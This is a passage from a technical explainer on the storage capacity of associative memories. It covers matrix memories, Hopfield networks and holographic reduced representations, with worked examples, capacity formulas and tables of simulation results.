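In the previous section, a matrix with d = 1,000 held 0.72 bits per weight under top-1 retrieval. The limiting formula gives the same figure for every d. Each correct answer conveys ln n nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), so n answers convey n ln n nats. At the threshold that is d²/2 nats, or half a nat (0.72 bits) for each of the d² weights. Because d cancels out, the figure is useful for estimating the capacity of larger systems, including language models.

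For d = 1,000, the stored information comes to about 90 kilobytes, while the weights take up four megabytes in the usual 32-bit format. The outer-product rule, at its limit of 8n ln n weights for n pairs, stores a quarter as much information, or 0.18 bits per weight.

Linear memories can exceed half a nat (0.72 bits) per weight. At d = 1,000, the corrected formula's 67,000 pairs would amount to 1.07 bits per weight, and this figure falls toward 0.72 as memories grow. A low-rank memory can also exceed half a nat. With d = 1,000 and a rank of 250, its two 1,000 × 250 layers have only 500,000 adjustable numbers in total, yet it can hold 30,000 pairs, or 0.9 bits per number. By the same limiting formula, a full matrix with 500,000 weights, for vectors of length 707, holds fewer than 25,000 pairs. Weights evidently store more when the vectors they connect are longer. This advantage is partly illusory,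 because the longer vectors of the candidate targets also have to be stored.

### Past the limit: targets that stay near the top

If n grows in proportion to d², the number of weights per pair stays fixed, but the number needed for top-1 retrieval of every pair rises with ln n, so retrieving every pair this way eventually becomes impossible. The correct target still usually scores higher than most wrong ones. For example, with d = 1,000 and 280,000 pairs, six times the top-1 limit, the correct score under the outer-product rule is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean wrong score, so for a typical key the correct target beats 97% of its competitors. But the correct scores again vary between keys, and for about one key in twenty the correct target beats 60% or fewer.

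Barnfield and colleagues calculated how many pairs the best weights can store under the looser criterion from the previous section's Quito example, in which the correct score only has to beat the average of its strongest competitors. They call this criterion the Tail-Average Margin, and r is the fraction of competitors in the average. For r = 0.15, every correct score has to reach 1.55 spreads, the average of the top 15% of a bell curve. Without any help, a correct score would be a random draw from the same bell curve. Each draw below 1.55 has to be lifted by its shortfall, and the average squared lift is 3.4, counting draws above 1.55 as zero. As in the simplified problem above, the total of the squared lifts can't exceed d², so the critical load n/d², beyond which the memory can no longer meet the criterion, is 1/3.4, or 0.29.

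The formula gives these limits for three choices of r. The last two columns follow from where the correct scores end up:

| Fraction r | Critical load n/d² | Pairs for d = 1,000 | Correct target is within the top | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.123 | 123,000 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.294 | 294,000 | 6% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 658,000 | 21% | 1.5 |

The targets rank higher than the criterion requires. For r = 0.15, the average they have to beat is at the 94th percentile of the wrong scores, so a correct score that reaches it is in the top 6%. The last column counts the information gained by narrowing the candidates to a shortlist, which is about four bits when 6% of them remain. By that measure, the weights yield more information when the memory holds more keys and gives a less precise answer for each.

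Training follows the same pattern as for top-1 retrieval. Below the critical load, it raises correct scores that are under a common floor to that floor and leaves the higher ones unchanged. In simulations with d = 400 and d = 600, the critical load and the distribution of ranks were close to the theory. The results hold for all but a vanishing fraction of the keys, so a few targets may still be further down the list.

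At r = 0.01, the memory holds 2.7 times as many pairs as the limiting formula gives for top-1 retrieval, but the shortlist for each key has up to 475 candidates and grows in proportion to n. If a reader could handle only a fixed number of candidates, such as ten, r would have to shrink as n increases. Barnfield and colleagues leave open how the capacity then changes from a fixed multiple of d² to d²/(2 ln n).

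## Counting the patterns a Hopfield network can hold

A Hopfield network is a linear associative memory with feedback. Each pattern is its own target, and the network uses its output as the next cue until the output stops changing. The final state is the answer, so the network needs no list of candidates. Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) described it as a memory that returns a whole item when given any large enough part of it.

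The weights follow the outer-product rule. For each stored pattern, the weight between two neurons gains 1/d if their values agree and loses 1/d if they differ. No neuron connects to itself. During retrieval the neurons update one at a time, in random order, each taking the sign of the weighted sum of the others' values.

### Energy and resting points

Three patterns in a network of eight neurons are enough to show retrieval working and failing:

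| Pattern | Values of neurons 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A | + + + + − − − − |
| B | + + − − + + − − |
| C | + − + − + − + − |

The arithmetic is easier without the factor 1/d, which doesn't affect any signs. When the network is in pattern A, each neuron receives five times its own value. A's match with itself contributes eight, B and C contribute nothing because they are at right angles to A, and the missing self-connection subtracts three. So no neuron changes, and A is a resting point. The same holds for B and C.

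If neuron 1 in pattern A is flipped, it receives an input of +5, so it flips back to + when it updates. But neuron 8, which should stay at −, now receives +1. If neuron 8 updates before neuron 1, it flips to +, and the network then stays permanently in the state − + + + − − − +, which is not a stored pattern.

Hopfield's way of analysing this was to give every state an energy,

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

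where s_i is the value of neuron i, w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different neurons. The energy is low when neurons with a positive weight between them agree and neurons with a negative weight disagree. A neuron that flips to match the sign of its input lowers the energy by twice the size of that input. In the example, the damaged pattern has an energy of −10. The right flip takes it to −20, and the wrong one to −12.

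Since every flip lowers the energy and the number of states is finite, the network must eventually come to rest. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses that this argument requires symmetric weights and neurons that update one at a time. If two neurons with a negative weight between them update simultaneously, they can switch from both + to both − and back forever. Even when both conditions hold, the network may come to rest in the wrong state.

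Apart from a constant, the energy equals −d/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps between the state and the stored patterns. Squaring removes the sign, so a pattern and its mirror image (the pattern with every sign reversed) have the same energy. Each stored pattern therefore creates two resting points.

At low load, a Hopfield network can recover a pattern even when many of its entries are wrong. When Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in 400 neurons and flipped 28% of the entries of one, the network recovered it exactly.

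### The chance that one neuron flips

Suppose the network starts in one of its n random stored patterns. That pattern contributes about 1 to each neuron's input, in the direction of the correct value. The other patterns contribute cross-talk, a sum of about nd random terms of size 1/d, so its standard deviation is √(nd)/d, or √(n/d). The neuron flips if the cross-talk opposes the correct value and is larger than 1. The probability of a flip is therefore about the probability that a normal variable falls more than √(d/n) standard deviations below its mean, which depends only on the load n/d.

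| Patterns, for d = 1,000 | Chance that a neuron flips | Flips per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 in 15 million | 0.00007 |
| 72 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 138 | 1 in 280 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1 in 79 | 13 |

Kleinfeld's (2005) lecture notes, *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*, give twice these chances because they also count harmless cases in which large cross-talk pushes the neuron in the right direction.

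The limits for exact storage follow from this estimate. A pattern is an exact resting point only if none of its d neurons flips. The chance that a neuron flips shrinks roughly as e^(−d/2n), so the expected number of flips in a pattern goes to zero if d/2n is larger than ln d, that is, if n is below d/(2 ln d). For all n patterns to be exact, none of their nd entries can flip, which halves the limit to d/(4 ln d). McEliece and colleagues proved both limits.

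For d = 1,000 the formulas give 72 and 36 patterns, and both are conservative estimates. With 72 patterns, about nine in ten are exact resting points. With 36, the chance that any entry in the memory is wrong is below 1%, and the expected number of wrong entries does not reach one until about 58 patterns.

### Why all the patterns fail together

At 138 patterns the table gives three or four immediate flips per pattern. Each flip changes the input to every other neuron and can cause further flips. Amit and colleagues worked out where the network settles, using the replica method that Giorlandino and colleagues later applied to linear memories. Dehghani gives the equations for a network without random noise in its updates, and they reduce to a short calculation.

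Let m be the overlap between the pattern and the state in which the network settles near it. It equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong entries, and it is also the strength of the signal. Let σ be the spread of the cross-talk once the feedback has run its course, and let s = m/σ be the ratio of signal to noise. Then

σ = √(n/d) / (1 − C), with C = √(2/π) · e^(−s²/2) / σ.

C measures how readily the neurons change sign when their inputs shift a little. It is near zero when few neurons are close to tipping, and then the cross-talk has the spread √(n/d) from before. Combining the formulas gives the load that belongs to each value of s:

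√(n/d) = m/s − √(2/π) · e^(−s²/2).

The share of wrong entries is the chance that a bell-curve noise falls more than s spreads below its average, so s determines m as well:

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Wrong entries | Load n/d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.105 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.130 |
| 2.13 | 1.7% | 0.138 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.136 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.101 |

As s increases, the load rises to a maximum of 0.138 and then falls. At the maximum, feedback has raised the share of wrong entries from about 0.35% to about 1.7%, close to the 1.5% that Amit and colleagues reported. Each load below the maximum has two solutions. The network settles in the one with fewer errors, and the other is unstable. As the load grows, the two solutions approach each other, and they merge at 0.138. Above that load, the network has no resting point near the pattern, so it drifts away even if it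 starts exactly in the pattern.

This explains why retrieval fails for all patterns at once. The rule stores every pattern with equal strength, and every pattern faces cross-talk of the same spread, so the same equation applies to each and loses its solution at the same load. A pattern stored twice would have double the signal and could stay retrievable after the others fail. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) calls the collapse a "blackout catastrophe". A linear memory, which has no feedback, loses accuracy gradually past its limit. The collapse does not erase anything from the weights, though. If 200 patterns are too many, subtracting the outer products of 100 of them makes the other 100 retrievable again.

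The threshold is sharp only in very large networks. In Dehghani's simulations of finite networks, which started from cues with 10% of the entries flipped, the drop was more gradual and its position shifted. The position also depended on whether retrieval was measured by the average overlap or by the share of patterns retrieved with an overlap above 0.9.

The replica calculation makes a simplifying assumption about the structure of the resting points, but removing it moves the threshold only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. Some texts, including *Inertial Asynchronous Computation*, still give 0.144, which comes from an early attempt at this correction. A rigorous proof is harder. In its survey of earlier results, *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) reports that the best proven guarantee is that the network can hold at least 0.113d patterns.

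### Resting points that nobody stored

In the eight-neuron example, the network got stuck in − + + + − − − +. That state is the majority vote, neuron by neuron, of A, the mirror image of B and the mirror image of C. It matches each of these three patterns at six of the eight neurons.

The same thing happens with any three random patterns in a large, lightly loaded network. At each neuron, the majority vote agrees with a given pattern unless both of the others oppose it, which happens a quarter of the time. The vote therefore has an overlap of 1/2 with each pattern. Its energy is about −3d/8, compared with −d/2 for a stored pattern, so its valley is shallower. It is still a valley because each neuron receives half the sum of the three patterns' values, which always has the sign of the majority.

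These mixtures can far outnumber the stored patterns. Ten patterns produce 20 intended resting points, counting mirror images, and 960 three-pattern mixtures, because there are 120 ways to choose three patterns and eight ways to choose their signs. Mixtures of five, seven or more patterns are also possible. But cross-talk disrupts mixtures more easily than stored patterns. In a three-pattern mixture, only two of the patterns agree at three-quarters of the neurons, so the signal there is 1/2 instead of 1. At a load of 0.1, cross-talk immediately flips about 6% of those neurons, compared with 0.08% of the neurons in a stored pattern. So as the load increases, the mixtures disappear before the stored patterns do.

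Other unwanted resting points have no sizeable overlap with any stored pattern. Physicists call them spin-glass states, after magnetic alloys whose atoms freeze in disordered directions. Amit and colleagues found that the stored patterns have the lowest energy only up to a load of about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.138, some spin-glass states have lower energy, but the patterns are still valleys, and a network that starts close enough to one still ends up there because it can only go downhill. *The dimensionality of the Hopfield model* (2026) calls these two ranges stable and metastable retrieval. Above 0.138, the landscape still has many valleys, but none of them identifies a stored pattern. The teaching paper *Learning About Learning* (2026) compares recall in this range to seeing a familiar face and recalling a random person.

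### What better weights can do

Under the outer-product rule, exact storage holds fewer bits per weight as the network grows. Venkatesh and Psaltis give about 1/(4 ln d) bits per weight for d neurons, which is 0.036 for a thousand neurons and 0.018 for a million. The rule is inefficient because it doesn't correct for accidental overlaps between patterns.

The pseudo-inverse rule corrects for overlaps between patterns. It is the version of the spectral rule from earlier in which every stored pattern comes back multiplied by the same number. For two patterns A and B with overlap c, it replaces the key A with (A − cB)/(1 − c²). The new key has an overlap of exactly 1 with A and 0 with B, so B adds no cross-talk when A is the cue. For n patterns, the rule computes all the new keys at once by inverting the matrix of overlaps. This works as long as no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, which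 limits the rule to at most d patterns with d entries each.

The best possible weights can store twice as many random patterns. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, notes that Gardner's limit of 2d applies when the weights need not be symmetric. Each neuron's d weights can then be set independently of the other neurons' weights, and the counting argument used earlier for linear memories gives the limit. If the weights aren't fitted to the patterns, a neuron's inputs for the n patterns are like random draws from a bell curve, and half of them have the wrong sign. Fitting the weights must shift each wrong draw to zero. The average squared shift is 1/2, counting correct draws as zero, and the total can't exceed d, so the limit is reached when n/2 = d, or n = 2d.

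This limit leaves no margin for damaged cues. If every input has to clear zero by a margin equal to the spread of the random draws, the average squared lift is 1.92, and the limit falls to 0.52d. With a margin of two spreads, it is 0.2d, or 200 patterns for d = 1,000. When 10% of the cue is wrong, a neuron with a two-spread margin still has a signal of 1.6 against a noise of 0.6, and it errs less than 0.4% of the time.

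In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained networks to a capacity close to Gardner's limit. Each neuron receives the correct value as well as input from the other neurons, and adjusts its weights so that both carry the same information about its output. Networks of 100 neurons trained to maximize this shared information, or redundancy, stored 159 patterns before accuracy dropped sharply. Networks trained only to make each neuron's output informative about the correct value stored 162, so the results don't show that redundancy is the best objective. The capacity test started from undamaged patterns and accepted small errors.

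The limit of 2d patterns is for large networks, so 200 is too high a benchmark for these networks, which stored a fifth fewer. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how often a single neuron can sort random inputs into two arbitrary classes. By his count, weights that store 159 random patterns in 100 neurons without error exist roughly nine times in ten, but weights that store 170 exist only about one time in five.

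Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques proved in 1985 that a network can be guaranteed to store at most d patterns if the patterns are arbitrary. With more than d patterns, the inputs to a neuron are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. An adversary can choose the neuron's values to match the signs of the coefficients in that sum. To store those values, the neuron's weights would have to produce outputs with the same signs as the coefficients. The sum of the outputs multiplied by their coefficients would then be positive, but the linear dependence makes it zero.

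This bound is lower than Gardner's because it covers the worst case. With 1,000 neurons, suitable weights almost certainly exist for 1,500 random patterns, but not for every possible set of 1,500 patterns. Sets smaller than the bound can also fail. For example, a network without self-connections cannot store two patterns that differ in a single neuron.

| Weights | Patterns | Criterion | Limit | For d = 1,000 |
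|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | Random | Every entry of all patterns | d/(4 ln d) | 36 |
| Outer product | Random | Every entry of most patterns | d/(2 ln d) | 72 |
| Outer product | Random | Settles with about 1.5% of entries wrong | 0.138d | 138 |
| Pseudo-inverse | Linearly independent | Every entry of all patterns | d | 1,000 |
| Best possible | Random | Every entry of all patterns | 2d | 2,000 |
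| Best possible | Arbitrary | Every entry of all patterns | At most d | At most 1,000 |

All six limits apply to neurons that output the sign of a weighted sum. The outer-product rule's energy depends on the squares of the overlaps, and networks with steeper energy functions can store far more patterns than any fixed multiple of d.

### Why correlated patterns break the outer-product rule

The outer-product rule depends on cross-talk cancelling. If the patterns have something in common, part of the cross-talk has a consistent direction and adds up instead.

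The simplest case is a bias toward one value. Suppose each entry has a 60% chance of being +1, so the average entry is 0.2. Two unrelated patterns then have an average overlap of 0.2², or 0.04. When the network is in one pattern, every other pattern pushes each neuron toward +1 with an average strength of 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. At 125 patterns these pushes total 1, which equals the signal, and the neurons that should be −1 flip. This limit doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so a network of a million neurons also fails by 125 patterns, although it could hold 138,000 unbiased ones. If 75% of the entries are +1, the limit is eight patterns. Tyulmankov reports that a 1987 analysis by Amit and colleagues also found that the plain rule stores at most a constant number of biased patterns, however large the network.

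Subtracting the average from each entry before storing it removes the consistent push, but Tyulmankov points out that the update rule must also change for the network to benefit fully. The potential benefit is large because each biased pattern contains less information, so the weights can hold more of them and Gardner's limit rises above 2d.

Stored patterns can also resemble each other. If A and B have an overlap of 0.8, they differ in only 10% of their entries. With A as the cue, the plain rule returns A plus 0.8 times B, so the signal is 0.2 instead of 1 wherever the two differ. At a load of 0.1, about a quarter of the neurons that distinguish A from B flip immediately. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) describes the network as pulled in several directions at the same time.

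The pseudo-inverse rule handles this case. The review calls it the projection method and presents it as Kanter and Sompolinsky's answer to correlated patterns. B no longer contributes when A is the cue, however similar the two are. But the corrected key is longer than the original by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), or 1.67 for an overlap c of 0.8, and it amplifies the noise from random errors in the cue by the same factor. This is hard to avoid, since only a tenth of the entries distinguish A from B at that overlap.

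### When the stored items are noisy copies

Sometimes the similar patterns are all imperfect copies of one original, and the memory should return that original. Agliari, Duarte Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral criteria for generalization in unsupervised Hebbian nets*, studied networks that store only such copies. Each hidden original, or archetype, has M examples. An example agrees with its archetype in a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the entries, where r is the quality of the examples and lies between 0 and 1, so r = 0.5 means 75% agreement.

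The outer-product rule automatically averages the examples. For any two neurons, the product of their values in an example is, on average, r² times the product in the archetype. The examples' errors are independent, so they shrink in the average as 1/√M. With 50 examples per archetype and r = 0.5, the archetype contributes 0.25 to each weight (leaving out the factor 1/d), and the examples' errors add noise of 0.14. With r = 0.3, which means 65% agreement, the archetype contributes only 0.09 and the noise stays at 0.14.

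Agliari and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the weight matrix to find the point at which the archetypes stand out from the noise. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, and in this network the directions with the largest eigenvalues come to dominate as the neurons update. The eigenvalues form two separate groups if the data are good enough, with the upper group belonging to the archetypes, and the groups merge if the data are poor. For 1,000 neurons, 100 archetypes and 50 examples of each, the groups are separate at r = 0.5 and merged at r = 0.3, and the formula gives a border of about 0.34.

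Such a network has received 5,000 vectors, 36 times as many as the 138 random patterns it could hold. It can't retrieve any individual example, but it can return the archetypes, which were never stored. Each archetype is in effect a mixture of its 50 examples, so whether a mixture counts as an error depends on what the memory is for.

Separation of the eigenvalues is necessary for recovering archetypes, but not always sufficient. In simulations where the examples outnumbered the neurons, the plain rule failed in part of the region where recovery should have been possible according to the formula. Agliari and colleagues then used a rule with an adjustable strength t, which is the outer-product rule at t = 0 and approaches the pseudo-inverse rule as t grows. Raising t weakens mixtures of different archetypes, but raising it too far ruins retrieval, because complete decorrelation preserves the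 differences between examples as if they were information. At the best intermediate value, recovery extended to the limit set by the eigenvalues.

Stojnic's analysis of October 2026 covers the same kind of data under the plain rule without relying on the eigenvalues. Its predictions matched simulations over the whole range of r. The simulations used 1,000 neurons and 2,000 stored examples, and started from cues with 2.5% of the entries wrong. At r = 1 the examples are identical copies, and the network needs at least 14.5 of them per archetype, which limits it to 138 archetypes. Repeating every pattern equally often therefore does not change capacity. When the examples are noisier, the network needs more of them. At r = 0.3 the eigenvalue formula requires about 35 per archetype, which leaves room for only 57 archetypes. Stojnic found that this formula is accurate for low r but becomes less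 consistent with the simulations as r increases.

Both analyses assume that the archetypes are random and unrelated. Natural data rarely form such neat groups, and the evidence for them is experimental. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) examined diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. These models reproduce their training images when trained on few and produce new images when trained on many. At intermediate training set sizes, they also repeatedly generate images that are not close to any training image, much as a Hopfield network keeps returning to a mixture. For handwritten digits, these repeated images were most common at slightly fewer than 21,400 training examples.

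## Counting the pairs a holographic vector can hold

A weight matrix can store the pair "Paris, France", but it can't easily use that pair as an item in a further pair, because its items are vectors of d numbers and its associations are grids of d² numbers. This is a problem for nested structures such as "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", where the thing hunger caused has its own parts, an eater and something eaten. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) solves this by compressing each association back into d numbers, so that a pair has the same form as any other item and can go into further pairs.

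A holographic memory adds several compressed pairs together into a single vector called a trace. A trace of dimension d = 1,000 reliably holds a few dozen pairs, compared with about 46,500 for the best 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

### One convolution by hand

The compression is called circular convolution. It starts with the grid that the outer-product rule would add to a matrix for one pair, and sums the entries along each diagonal that runs from top right to bottom left. A diagonal that leaves the grid on one side continues on the other. A d-by-d grid has d such diagonals, so the result is a vector of d numbers. Combining two vectors this way is called binding.

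Binding solves the problem that a plain sum of words can't show who saw whom, which Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, discuss as the "superposition catastrophe". *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) uses the example of a green circle and a blue triangle. Here are invented vectors with d = 3:

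- green (1, 1, −1) goes with circle (1, −1, −1)
- blue (−1, 1, 1) goes with triangle (1, 1, 1)

The grid for the first pair has green along the top and circle down the side:

| | 1 | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **−1** | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **−1** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal from the top left corner continues with the last entry of the middle row and the middle entry of the bottom row, and it sums to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The next diagonal sums to 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the last to −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. So green bound with circle is (1, 1, −3). Blue bound with triangle is (1, 1, 1), and the trace of both pairs is (2, 2, −2).

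To find which shape was green, we bind the trace with a copy of green that keeps the first entry in place and reverses the order of the others. This copy is (1, −1, 1), and binding gives (6, −2, −2). The dot product of this result is 10 with circle and 2 with triangle, so the answer is circle.

The same procedure for blue gives (−2, −2, 6). The correct answer, triangle, has three positive entries, so two of the three signs are wrong. Triangle still scores 2 and circle −6, so the memory chooses correctly between the two shapes. But if the candidates also include the colours, blue has the highest score, 6. Whether the memory answers correctly therefore depends on the candidates as well as the trace.

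### Why the answer is noisy

Part of the noise comes from the other pairs, as in any superposed memory. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) describes compressed binding as an approximation to the full outer product that gives up exactness to keep the memory size fixed.

The rest of the noise comes from unbinding, because the rearranged copy of the cue is only an approximate inverse. If the trace contains only the green circle, unbinding returns (5, −3, −3), which is three times circle plus an error of (2, 0, 0). Plate calculated this error for long random vectors whose entries have variance 1/d. Each returned entry is the correct entry, slightly rescaled, plus noise whose variance is almost exactly 1/d. So even when the trace holds a single pair, the returned vector contains about as much noise as signal.

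Almost every vector has an exact inverse, but using it usually makes the recalled vector noisier. Any vector can be written as a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and convolving two vectors multiplies their strengths at each frequency. The exact inverse divides by the cue's strength, so at frequencies where the cue is weak, it greatly amplifies the other pairs' contributions. The approximate inverse multiplies by the cue's strength instead, which is inexact but stable. The two inverses are the same for keys that have equal strength at every frequency, which Plate calls unitary. With such keys, a single pair can be recalled without error.

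With n pairs in the trace, the noise is about √n times as long as the target. On a scale where identical vectors have a similarity of 1, the similarity between the returned vector and the target is then about 1/√(n + 1), which is 0.71 for one pair, 0.30 for ten and 0.12 for 72. *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026) reaches the same formula for n pairs plus one added noise vector, using a simpler binding that multiplies vectors of +1s and −1s entry by entry. It treats the returned vector as unreliable for more than five pairs unless the system compares it with a table of known vectors.

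Such a table is a clean-up memory. Plate's version stores every item that the system might have to return. It takes a noisy vector and outputs the closest stored one, or reports that nothing is close enough. In Plate's simulations it was an array, and the program computed the dot product of the noisy vector with each entry. Plate thought Hopfield networks were a poor choice because they hold so few patterns.

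The clean-up memory is also why a vector of d numbers can hold several pairs of vectors of the same length. The trace stores them very imprecisely, with enough detail to recognise an item but not to rebuild it. Picking one item out of M takes log₂ M bits, however long the vectors are, so n pairs take at most 2n log₂ M bits. In Plate's example, three pairs drawn from 1,024 items need just under 60 bits, which fit easily in a trace of 512 numbers.

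### From noise to a ceiling

The correct target scores about 1. Each pair in the trace also adds a random amount of about 1/√d to the score of any wrong candidate, so n pairs produce noise with a spread of √(n/d). In a matrix memory the spread is only √n/d, because two chance overlaps reduce the noise from each unrelated pair. Convolution sums the diagonals of that matrix, which removes one of the two reductions.

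Retrieval fails when the highest of the M wrong scores, which is about √(n/d) · √(2 ln M), reaches 1. The ceiling is therefore

n = d/(2 ln M).

For d = 1,000 and M = 1,000, this gives 72 pairs. A Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons can store the same number of patterns and recall most of them exactly, because its noise also has a spread of √(n/d) and can also cause an error in 1,000 ways, one for each neuron.

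A trace stores about as much information per number as a matrix does. At the ceiling, its n answers carry n ln M = d/2 nats, or half a nat (0.72 bits) per number, which is also the limit for a linear associative memory with the best possible weights. For vectors of the same length, a trace holds fewer pairs than a matrix because it has fewer numbers. A matrix with 1,000 weights connects vectors of only about 32 entries and, by the limiting formula for matrices, holds just over 100 pairs.

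Plate's tables show a small correction for random Gaussian vectors. The pair containing the cue adds as much noise as two other pairs to each wrong score, and as much as six to the correct score. This lowers capacity by a few pairs at most and matters mainly for short vectors.

### How many pairs come back reliably

At the ceiling, retrieval is far from reliable, because the correct score fluctuates as much as the wrong ones. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, worked out the accuracy for any load. Let s = √(d/n) be the ratio of signal to noise. The probability that a cue retrieves the right item is

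p = ∫ φ(h) · [Φ(h + s)]^(M−1) dh,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve draw is below x. The formula measures scores in units of the noise. The correct score is then s plus a random draw h, and each of the M − 1 wrong scores is below it with probability Φ(h + s). Raising this to the power M − 1 gives the chance that all of them are below it, and the integral averages over h. When s is zero, the formula gives 1/M, which is pure guessing.

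The accuracy depends on n and d only through their ratio, and it doesn't depend on how the vectors' entries are distributed except when n is very small. Frady and colleagues applied the formula to several kinds of binding by treating each as a recurrent network. At every step the network multiplies its state by a fixed matrix that preserves lengths, then adds the next item, so an item's position in the sequence serves as its key. The formula closely matched simulations with up to thousands of dimensions. They also used it to predict the effect of damage. For example, flipping 10% of the trace's signs reduces the capacity by about 36%.

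For d = 1,000 and M = 1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Pairs in the trace | Cues answered correctly | Bits retrieved per number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 99.1% | 0.29 |
| 50 | 88% | 0.41 |
| 72 | 68% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 47% | 0.37 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.21 |

So a trace can hold about 30 pairs if 99% of cues must retrieve the right item. An approximate formula that Frady and colleagues fitted for high accuracy gives 28. The limit is about 20 if 99% of traces must return every pair correctly.

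Plate's own estimate is lower still. It says that n pairs need a vector of length

d = 4.5 (n + 0.7) ln(M/(30q⁴)),

where q is the chance of at least one error. For d = M = 1,000 and q = 0.01 this allows nine pairs. Plate had set a harder task, in which the reader of the trace doesn't know the keys and has to test every combination of two items against a fixed threshold. For known keys, the nine pairs are a large underestimate.

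### What experiments found

Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, compared methods of binding and adding vectors. For each method they made a clean-up memory of 1,000 random vectors, drew some at random, bound them into pairs and added the pairs up. Then they tried to recover every member of every pair. They varied the number of pairs from 2 to 50 and the length of the vectors from 4 to 1,156, and averaged ten runs. This is how long the vectors had to be to recover 15 pairs with 99% accuracy:

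| Method | Entries of the trace | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier version of Plate's method | Angles | 340 |
| Sparse vectors, shifted in segments | 0 or 1, mostly 0 | 410 |
| Entrywise multiplication | Whole numbers | 490 |
| Plate's method | Real numbers | 520 |
| Entrywise multiplication, signs only | +1 or −1 | 780 |

Frady and colleagues' formula predicts that this test needs vectors of about 490 entries. Entrywise multiplication needed that many, and Plate's method needed close to the same number. The signs-only version keeps only the sign of each sum, which loses about a third of the squared signal-to-noise ratio, so its vectors must be about 1.6 times as long, or 770 entries.

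Schlegel and colleagues stress that these lengths don't measure storage. The signs-only trace is the longest in the table, but each entry takes one bit, so it fits in 780 bits. A trace of 520 real numbers takes 16,640 bits in the usual 32-bit format, although lower precision would often do. Length also understates the storage needed by a newer method. In *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, Yeung, Zou and colleagues (2024) replace each entry of the Fourier version with a small m × m matrix. They report that this stores bound pairs better than the Fourier version, but a vector with the same number of entries then contains m² times as many numbers.

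In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) bound n pairs, drew n random distractors, and counted a retrieval as wrong if any distractor scored higher than the true item. Errors rose slowly up to a certain number of pairs and then rapidly, which they call "a fairly hard limit". In the table for d = 1,000, accuracy likewise falls by less than one percentage point between 20 and 30 pairs, then by 31 points between 30 and 72. This decline is still much more gradual than the collapse of a Hopfield network, because a holographic trace has no feedback and a failed retrieval doesn't affect the other cues.

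Ganesan and colleagues also found that the capacity of Plate's original vectors did not grow in proportion to d, contrary to the theory. They had trouble binding more than ten pairs, which they attribute to numerical instability and errors in the approximate inverse. Forcing each vector to have equal strength at every frequency restored the linear growth. In tests by Schlegel and colleagues, however, the length required for Plate's method rose roughly linearly up to 50 pairs, so the failure may depend on details of the implementation. In any case, imposing equal strengths takes little computation.

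In the same work, a single vector represents hundreds of thousands of labels at once. This is consistent with the limit because the training method needs only the average response to be accurate for absent labels, and in every dataset it has to extract fewer than 76 labels individually on average.

### Bits per component

The last column of the table for d = 1,000 gives the information in the answers, allowing for the wrong ones. It peaks at a little over 0.4 bits per number, when roughly a quarter of the answers are wrong. Frady and colleagues found a peak of nearly 0.4 bits for a list of 27 symbols and slightly above 0.5 for very long lists. Even those long lists fall short of the limit of 0.72 bits, because accuracy at the ceiling improves very slowly as M grows.

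They also trained a linear network with 1,000 neurons to test whether codes learned by gradient descent could beat random ones. Its accuracy rose to the theoretical curve for random codes but no higher.

Adding vectors uses their components inefficiently. The sum of two random vectors of +1s and −1s has entries of −2, 0 and 2, which could carry 1.5 bits each, but only about 0.5 bits can be retrieved. Without superposition, a single vector from a well-designed list carries a full bit per component. Frady and colleagues point out that part of the loss is a trade for convenience, because any item can be read with a single comparison with the list.

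The ceiling of d/(2 ln M) applies to reading each pair in one step, and reading in several steps can recover more. Plate suggested subtracting the items already read from a stored sequence, which removes their cross-talk. Suppose a trace of 1,000 numbers holds 50 pairs, and the first reading gets about 44 right and 6 wrong. The second reading subtracts the current guesses for all the other pairs before reading each one. The correct guesses cancel their pairs, while each wrong guess leaves one true pair in place and adds a false one. The remaining noise is about that of 12 pairs, which is low enough for practically every cue to succeed.

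### What the trace holds and what the list holds

If we fix the number of pairs and solve the ceiling for M, the list can be as long as

M = e^(d/2n).

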